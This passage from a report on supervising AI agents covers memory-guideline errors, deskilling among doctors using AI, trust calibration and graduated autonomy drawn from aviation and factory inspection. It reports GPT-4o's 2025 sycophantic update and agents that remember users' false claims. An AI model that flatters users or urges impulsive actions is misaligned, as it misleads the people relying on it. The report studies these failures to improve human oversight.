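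2. **Fix it.** Jayaram and colleagues reworded the guideline by hand, telling the agent to set the page limit itself and continue until a page comes back empty. An even better fix would be a tool that always fetches every page, which leaves the agent no rule to misapply.
3. **Add a test.** The company creates imaginary suppliers with 0, 4, 5 and 12 unpaid invoices. The old rule gives the right answer for the first three, so only the supplier with 12 exposes the fault. The team should confirm that the old version fails the test before relying on it.
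4. **Check past work.** The fault leaves a trace, because every affected lookup returned exactly five invoices. If 240 of the 3,000 lookups made under the old rule did so, software can repeat those 240 and find the ones that should have returned more. Staff then correct the balances and any payments based on them.

The fourth step, searching for other cases of the same error, is easy to forget but may matter most. A person who misunderstands a rule might misapply it to a few dozen invoices before someone notices, while an agent could misapply it to thousands. But the search is much easier if the agent keeps a complete log.

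One successful run doesn't prove that a fix worked. When Jayaram and colleagues ran identical versions of the DeepSeek agent, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, although the total number of successes hardly changed. They treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise. With the reworded guideline, success on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, but that is only four tasks, so the broader gain is unproven. The evidence that the new guideline is better comes mainly from knowing why the old one failed.

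Jayaram and colleagues' system has no automatic way to detect a guideline that is wrong or out of date. They say they wouldn't let an agent maintain its memory unattended without such a check.

### When feedback rewards pleasant answers

Feedback can also teach a system the wrong thing when reviewers reward what they like. Suppose a developer trains a model on a main score for quality, plus a weight *w* times the share of users who press thumbs-up. An honest answer scores 0.7 for quality and pleases 60% of users. A flattering one scores 0.6 and pleases 80%. Training favours the honest answer only if

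0.7 + 0.6*w* > 0.6 + 0.8*w*, so *w* < 0.5

These invented numbers show that a small change in the weight can reverse which answer wins, even if users' opinions stay the same.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

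OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

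OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also used measurements of sycophancy as a reward signal in training GPT-5, released in August 2025. The rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to elicit them.

Training doesn't remove sycophancy already saved in an agent's notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal agents that had stored users' claims in their notes and later relied on those claims. Without a correction, the agents failed 35.3% of follow-up tasks in one agent program and 36.5% in another. Two messages telling the agent to correct its notes reduced the failure rate to about 30%, and worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. A strong instruction before the agent saved anything worked about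 as well as correcting the notes afterwards.

A deployer can make the same mistake as OpenAI if it uses one approval button to record both "this is correct" and "I like this". Reviewers should record errors of fact separately from preferences about style.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers need feedback too, especially on the errors they let through. They also need to maintain their skill at recognising errors, which using AI may weaken.

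The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres began using AI on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The team compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

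The comparison wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The team still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

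In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than their colleagues without AI but fewer than the 28.4% before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But the change in patients or the heavier workload could also have lowered the later detection rates, both with and without AI.

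Two other studies found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
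| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 for adenomas in Poland, so a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland is unlikely. However, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary.

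A Japanese hospital is a closer comparison because its doctors also worked both with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in detection without AI. But doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. So AI may reduce doctors' unaided performance during the period when they use it, but nobody has shown a lasting loss.

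In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors can reasonably practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, but that it is dangerous for a hospital not to preserve the skills it needs if the tool fails or misleads. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

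Some skills stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This example is a good argument against preserving every old skill, but it doesn't apply to the skills people need to check a machine's work.

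### Where future reviewers come from

Even if today's experts keep their skills, they will eventually retire. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs removes the work that would train future reviewers. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

Suppose a firm needs 20 expert reviewers and one retires each year. Training takes eight years and half of the juniors leave, so the firm hires two juniors a year. If it stops hiring, it saves money at once, and juniors already in training replace the experts who retire over the next eight years. After that, it loses one reviewer a year and would need eight years to train a replacement. Each firm may hope to hire experts trained by its competitors, but that won't work if they all stop training juniors.

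The mechanism is plausible, but Catalini and colleagues support it with a model, not data on hiring or training. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports early signs that relying on AI weakens the abilities of software engineers as well as doctors. It also cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills, though this shows only that the concern is common. The results of the less experienced Norwegian doctors are modest evidence against the argument, since they found more polyps with AI and did no worse afterwards. But these doctors were still doing the colonoscopies themselves, so their results are weak evidence about juniors whose work has disappeared. Some of them also did only a few procedures after the AI was removed.

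The fact-checking results suggested that a firm may also need fewer reviewers as its systems improve. But the remaining cases may require more expertise, and the amount of work may grow.

Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as a partial replacement for junior work. A deployer that records its caught errors already has much of the material for this. Juniors can judge old cases, including correct ones, and learn the right answer immediately. But the experts' recorded judgments can also train the software that replaces them, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Experts who expect to lose their jobs have less reason to explain their corrections carefully.

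Juniors can also do some real work without AI. When the deployer draws a random sample to measure the system's error rate, a junior could redo each task before an expert decides the right answer. This would take more of the expert's time, but the junior would get practice on real cases and feedback on every one.

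## How people's trust follows a track record

A deployer that counts errors by kind of task has a track record for the system, but the staff who decide whether to accept a particular output may never see it. They rely largely on the results they remember, which can lead them to trust the system too much, too little or on the wrong tasks.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is acting on the system's output, which a person who trusts the system may or may not do.

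How much people rely on an automated system depends on more than how much they trust it. A clerk who expects an AI agent to get 99% of invoices right may still open every one, because a single bad payment could prevent a promotion. A clerk who doubts the agent may approve 200 invoices unread because they are due by five o'clock. Besides trust, Lee and See list workload, time pressure, the effort of switching the automation on and people's confidence in their own skill among the influences on reliance. They also cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were less likely to use them.

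A company can measure trust by asking the clerk how many of the next 100 foreign-currency invoices the agent will get right. It can measure reliance by counting how many invoices the clerk accepts without opening them. The share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve also measures reliance, but we can't tell from it whether they thought the commands were safe or just wanted the job finished.

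### How trust falls and recovers

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray ran experiments in which people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant. The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could leave each one on or take over by hand. They also rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four of these experiments, which included temporary and continuous faults.

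When a fault appeared, trust fell over several runs instead of all at once, and it also took time to recover. Lee and See describe this as an exponential change. In a simple version, trust moves a fixed share *k* of the way towards its new level on each run:

new trust = old trust + *k* × (final level − old trust)

Suppose an operator's trust is 8 out of 10, the fault will eventually bring it down to 4, and *k* is 0.25. Trust then falls to 7, 6.25 and 5.7 over the next three runs. An operator with a low *k* will keep trusting a system for too long after it breaks and will be too slow to trust it again once it is repaired.

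Operators tended to take manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automatic controller, and to leave it on when they trusted it more. A model based on their ratings of both kinds of trust and each operator's general bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of the three controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, although the plant was much simpler than most workplaces.

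Trust did not fully recover even when the automation became more reliable. Lee and See suggest this may be because an operator who has taken manual control can no longer see how well the controller would have done. Trust may also keep growing despite occasional faults, because people monitor a trusted system less. Random checks help with both problems if the deployer shows staff the results and keeps testing the system on work that people have taken back.

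A fault in one controller lowered the operators' trust in it, but not in similar controllers that worked independently. Lee and See also report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. An AI agent is probably harder to judge in this way, because its user sees the same text box for the tasks it does well and the tasks it does badly.

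### Right on average or right in each case

Besides calibration, Lee and See consider resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well a person distinguishes between levels of capability in deciding how much to trust a system. Specificity is whether that trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

The earlier example of 800 domestic and 200 foreign-currency invoices shows why these matter too. Suppose two clerks estimate the agent's error rates.

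| | Domestic | Foreign-currency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error rate | 1.25% | 20% | 5% |
| First clerk's estimate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Second clerk's estimate | 0.5% | 8% | 2% |

The second clerk will make better decisions, even though the first is exactly right on average and the second expects fewer than half of the errors. At the costs used earlier, a check is worth making if the error rate is above about 1.5%, so the second clerk will check only the foreign-currency invoices, which is correct. The first will check everything or, with time for only 200 invoices, pick them at random and see about 10 of the 50 errors, while the second would see 40. For someone deciding what to check, knowing where the errors are matters more than knowing how many there are, unless they underestimate the total so badly that they check nothing.

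People who are generally willing to trust machines may still be good at noticing when they fail. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See raise the possibility that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

### When people see a mistake

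People sometimes stop using a system that performs better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this, each with 206 to 1,036 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. Their task was to predict how well real students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. Others saw 15 of their own, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

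The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, people without special expertise followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included predicting the popularity of songs and estimating quantities from an image.

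The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, although others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. They also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, as most of Dietvorst's participants did. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. An expert who reviews a machine's work may therefore be among the people most likely to reject good advice.

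People also respond to what they know about past performance. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study which had concluded that people always prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. They found that people preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when it was known to be better. *In Praise of Computation* reports more mixed results. Across a range of settings, people divided about equally between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

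Patients accepted an AI with a better record, while forecasters rejected a model they had seen perform better. One likely reason for the difference is that a summary of the record gives each mistake its proper weight, while someone who watches the predictions one by one remembers the worst ones. Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour has an outsized effect on people's trust in it.

This may also explain why the reviewers in earlier sections so often trusted the machine too much. Dietvorst's participants learned the true result after every practice prediction, so they noticed each error. A doctor who accepts a plausible wrong diagnosis usually isn't corrected at the time, so even someone who reacts too harshly to the errors they notice can accept many others.

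### Why one answer is a poor guide to the next

Even someone who notices every error has to decide what each one implies about other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people make this kind of judgment. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

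People didn't revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the team concentrated on pairs that seemed related. It then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. The model predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. It also predicted that they would take difficulty into account as they do when judging a person. A right answer to a basic question about colour hardly affected what they expected on advanced chemistry, but a wrong one made them more doubtful.

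Reasoning like this can make a more capable system worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who tests both may give the first model only arithmetic and the second all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, the second model will get a third of its work wrong and the first none, even though the second can do everything the first can.

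To look for this in real models, the study scored how well people's predicted expectations matched the results of eight models. If a person expects a model to answer a question correctly with probability *b*, the score for that question is *b* if the model is right and *α*(1 − *b*) if it is wrong. A larger *α* puts more weight on the model's mistakes. With *α* at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569 after scaling to a maximum of 1. With *α* at 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure, it had the worst, 0.379. The reversal is small, since the best score at that setting was 0.392. All eight models are now several generations old.

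In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) attribute the mistake to "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for a machine. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. They paid 911 people to predict its answers and 222 to predict another person's. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder. The effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT as for a person, but for ChatGPT it should have been zero.

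A similar assumption affects predictions about a machine's choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were much closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

More experience does not necessarily correct the assumption. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people assigned 60 problems one at a time to either a person or an AI, and saw whether each answer was right. Colours marked each problem as easy or hard for people. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would get an average of 72% right. But among participants who used an AI with a name and a human-like manner, 34% ended up giving it every problem, which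 reduces the average to 66%. They seem to have concluded that an AI that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones.

The assumption can also make people too suspicious. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some wrong answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were stranger. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to put the seat or, more strangely, recommend a brand of baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the stranger mistakes. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable mistakes. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use the chatbot.

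Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so the parents who left probably missed out on good advice. People also lose the most trust over the errors they are most likely to catch, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. A parent will ignore baby food advice in reply to a question about car seats, but may act on an answer that recommends the wrong seat.

### What users of a coding agent do

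Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people let Claude Code run with full automatic approval more often as they gained experience with it. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

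Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation, since 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

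Another explanation is that some users may have turned on automatic approval because they were tired of approval requests, whether or not the agent had proved reliable. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default.

The rise in interruptions suggests that at least some experienced users are watching, since we would expect interruptions to stay level or fall if habit were the whole explanation. But it doesn't show that they watch more closely than before. A user who reviews each action before it runs can stop the agent by refusing one, so some of the added interruptions may only replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who dislike the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the figures partly reflect who keeps using it as well as the effects of experience.

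Other data from the study are mixed on whether trust follows performance. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff reduced their interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with trust following performance, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but if oversight followed difficulty, it should still increase on complex work.

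Whether interrupting helps also depends on how long the agent runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a user can easily watch. In early January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch for that long, and an interruption is too late if the agent has already deleted data. To test whether experienced users have become better supervisors, researchers would have to plant harmless but visible errors in automatically approved sessions and count how many users stop the agent in time.

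### How AI agents trust one another

AI agents also check a partner less when it has a good record. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a game in which four agents had to work out a four-part password. Each agent could solve one part and pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that submitted a wrong password was out of the game. If nobody submitted a password, the game removed an agent at random. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a script whose answers Chen controlled. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

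| Checks per game | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models reduced their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. When the partner failed once, in the first game, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did with a perfect partner but less than with no memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as with no memory, and Sonnet's total did not change. To test how failures affect trust that had already formed, Chen had the partner answer correctly for three games and then fail twice. Opus's average rose from 1.3 checks to 2.5, and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9.

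The timing of the failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures came four games apart. Chen argues that an agent that only counted failures would not behave like this. But the difference could be sensible, since failures close together are more likely to have a lasting cause.

These experiments are small, with five or ten runs of each condition and puzzles that require only simple arithmetic, but they are still a warning to deployers that use one agent to check another. An agent that remembers its partner's good record may check less, much as a person does. If the deployer wants constant checking, it can start the checker without that memory each time. This costs more, and too much checking worked badly in Chen's game, where Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest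 score in every condition, almost always because nobody submitted a password. But the game has a heavy penalty for hesitation, and a payments department can usually wait.

### What improves calibration

The most obvious improvement is to show people the system's accuracy on each kind of task. A clerk who sees separate error rates for domestic and foreign-currency invoices, rather than a single figure of "95% accurate", knows which invoices to check more closely. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. People relied on faulty automation when they already knew about the fault, and preferred a medical AI that they knew had the better record. Vafa and colleagues recommend interfaces that show where a model does well, but did not test one.

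The evidence is better for giving people information about individual cases, though the effects are modest. The AI's probabilities in the fact-checking experiment improved results by 3.4 percentage points, and the warnings shown to doctors improved them by 7.6 points.

Presenting a system differently may help as much. Dreyfuss and Raux repeated their 60-problem experiment with an AI described as a "black box", without a name or human mannerisms. The share of people who gave it all the work fell from 34% to 15%, and the share who divided the work in the best way rose from 55% to 73%. The second result is barely statistically significant, and the experiment was small, but a company can make this change at almost no cost.

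Results are more mixed when people practice and are shown the errors. Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer after each of 15 predictions and became less willing to use the better forecaster. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 45% of those who used the human-like AI still divided the work badly after 60 problems with feedback. Even after training on AI, the doctors in Pakistan did much worse when the advice was flawed.

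Practice will probably work better if people make a prediction before they see each result, and if they see their results totaled by kind of task at the end. Otherwise one strange mistake can outweigh dozens of ordinary successes. Practice should also include easy tasks the system fails and hard ones it gets right, since people predict these cases badly. Doing some of the work by hand may help too. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which taking over a monitoring task for ten minutes made people substantially better at noticing later automation failures.

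Some measures make people rely on a system more without making them better at judging when to rely on it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing adjustments is useful when people are rejecting a good system, but harmful when they already accept too much of its output. A deployer should check whether such a measure makes staff accept more wrong outputs as well as more right ones.

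The deployer can also ask staff to estimate the error rate for each kind of task and compare their estimates with the record. A clerk who expects errors in 1% of domestic invoices and 2% of foreign-currency ones is nearly right about the first and far too optimistic about the second. A general warning that the agent makes mistakes would probably make the clerk more suspicious of both, while showing the clerk the error rate for each kind would correct only the wrong estimate.

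## Rules for giving and withdrawing autonomy

A written rule states in advance how many correct results an automated system needs on a given kind of task before people check it less, and which results bring the checking back. The rule is only as good as the record behind it, but it avoids several mistakes people make when they judge from memory, such as giving a strange error more weight than other errors, trusting a system with hard tasks because it succeeded on easy ones, or letting the decision depend on how busy the manager is.

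Without a rule for granting autonomy, users tend to expand permissions out of habit. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 the share of Claude Code users with permission rules that let some commands run without approval was rising by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Clicking "don't ask again" turns a single approval into a lasting permission that a later error doesn't cancel.

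### Ten good batches

Factories have used rules like this for decades. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, helped work out how to judge a batch from a random sample, and the US military turned the method into a standard, MIL-STD-105. Its last version, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), has three strengths of inspection and rules for switching between them. Every supplier starts on normal inspection.

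| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | The last 10 batches passed, their samples contained few enough defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, a sample is borderline, production becomes irregular, or there is another good reason |
| Normal to tightened | 2 batches fail out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 batches in a row pass |
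| Tightened to no acceptance | 5 batches in total fail during tightened inspection |

After the last of these changes, the supplier has to correct the problem before inspection resumes, and it resumes at the tightened level.

Popular summaries leave out many of these conditions. A chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives only the batch counts, and stops acceptance after five batches in a row on tightened inspection, whether or not they failed. One missing condition is the limit on total defects. A batch can pass with a few defects in its sample, so without that limit, ten passes in a row could all be near misses.

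The rules also let an inspector who feels uneasy refuse to reduce inspection, or restore normal inspection without waiting for a failure. But an inspector who likes a supplier can't reduce inspection until the record allows it. Letting judgment add checks, but requiring a track record to remove them, is a good principle for automated systems too.

The counts separate good suppliers from bad ones quite well. A supplier whose batches each have a 95% chance of passing will pass ten in a row about 60% of the time, while one with an 80% chance per batch will do so only 11% of the time. In any five batches, the better supplier has a 2% chance of at least two failures and the worse one has a 26% chance.

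The Department of Defense cancelled the standard in 1995, but later standards still use its rules. A version from the standards body ASTM keeps the same conditions for reduced inspection. The military's replacement, MIL-STD-1916, as reproduced by eMilSpec, also requires the supplier to correct the cause of the defects before leaving tightened inspection, and to have a satisfactory quality system before moving to reduced inspection.

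### Airliners with two engines

Aviation has applied the same idea to trust in a machine. A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other, so US rules long kept these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed. As engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the limit under the ETOPS programme, now short for "extended operations". The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) lists limits of 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, 180 in 1988 and, on some North Pacific flights, 207 in 2000.

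To qualify by its record, a combination of aircraft and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service across all airlines. Its rate of engine shutdowns in flight, averaged over the past 12 months, also has to be low enough. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets these limits:

| Permitted flying time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
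|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours |

For the first step, a combination with a rate above 0.02 also needs a list of corrections that would lower the rate to 0.02. The airline also needs its own track record. Under the guidance in force before 2007, it had to operate the combination for 12 months before flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and for another 12 months at that limit before flying up to 180 minutes away.

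The minimum record of 250,000 hours is short for testing the strictest limit. A combination meets that limit if it has had no more than two shutdowns in that time. One with twice the permitted rate would average five, but would have two or fewer about one time in eight. The FAA therefore doesn't rely on the count alone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* requires airlines to report each shutdown within 96 hours and investigate its cause. If an airline's rate exceeds 0.05, 0.03 or 0.02, depending on how far it flies from airports, it must review its operations and report within 30 days. A single airline's rate can vary a lot by chance, so it makes sense that exceeding the limit leads to an investigation and not an automatic ban.

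Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The longer flights were safe partly because of the engines' record and partly because the FAA also required protection for when an engine did fail, including fire suppression that lasts the whole diversion and enough fuel to reach the airport.

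The FAA can withdraw permission much faster than it grants it. On April 17, 2018, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) restricted Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines. The order took effect that day, without prior public comment, and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. According to AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018), the order cut the ETOPS limit from 330 minutes to 140 for an engine type that powered about a quarter of all 787s. Aircraft with some versions of the engine lost ETOPS permission entirely.

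The reason was a fault that the shutdown rate could easily have missed. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the chance that the second engine also fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000 if failures are independent. But Rolls-Royce had found that compressor blades could vibrate and crack at high thrust, and the remaining engine has to run at high thrust after the first one stops. One failure therefore made the other more likely. An engineer who understands such a mechanism should be able to withdraw permission before the shutdown rate rises.

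A new aircraft can also qualify without a long record. The Boeing 777 was the first to use "Early ETOPS", in which the manufacturer shows that it has removed the faults of earlier designs and puts the aircraft through much harder tests. It must then report and resolve problems under a special system for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. Similarly, a deployer could let an AI agent start above the lowest level of autonomy if the agent has passed realistic tests and its early errors in real work get extra attention.

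### Trainee doctors

Teaching hospitals give trainees autonomy one activity at a time. They divide a specialty into "entrustable professional activities", such as caring for a healthy newborn, and decide how much supervision each trainee needs for each one. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* gives a scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan. Trainees first watch, then work jointly with a supervisor, then work alone with the supervisor standing by. After that, the supervisor checks everything, then only the key items, then the key items only if needed. Finally, trainees work independently and teach others. For resident doctors in the United States, LSU GME's *Supervision and Accountability* calls the lightest form of supervision "oversight", in which a senior doctor reviews the care afterwards.

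Trust earned this way varies greatly between activities. Schumacher, West and colleagues (2020) collected 25,503 ratings of 1,987 paediatric residents for *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*. In only 8 of the 17 activities, at least 90% of residents had reached the level for unsupervised practice by the end of training. The estimate for common behavioural and mental health problems was 58%, a gap that a single rating for paediatrics would have hidden.

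The ratings are committees' judgments, not counts of errors, so they don't show how often unsupervised residents make mistakes. In 14% of cases, the committee said it couldn't assess the resident on that activity. A deployer should also allow "can't assess" as an answer, and keep the level of review unchanged when there is too little evidence.

Hospitals also rely on trainees to call for help, which AI agents do less dependably. So even at the stage where people routinely check only an agent's doubtful cases, they still need to check some of the rest at random.

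### A ladder for one kind of task

Suppose an agent processes 1,000 domestic invoices a month. The company could use four levels of review:

1. **Full review.** A clerk checks every invoice before payment.
2. **Sampled review.** A clerk checks a random 200 before payment, plus any that the agent flags as doubtful.
3. **Flagged cases.** A clerk checks only flagged invoices before payment, and a random 50 afterwards.
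4. **Audit afterwards.** The agent pays without prior review, and a clerk checks a random 50 later.

To decide on promotion, the company can start with a rough belief about the error rate and update it with each result. The usual way to describe such a belief is a beta distribution with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like *a* errors and *b* correct results already seen. Suppose the company starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 19, an expected error rate of 5%. After *n* random checks with *k* errors, *a* becomes 1 + *k* and *b* becomes 19 + *n* − *k*. If there are no errors, the probability that the true rate is below a limit *t* is

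1 − (1 − *t*)¹⁹⁺ⁿ

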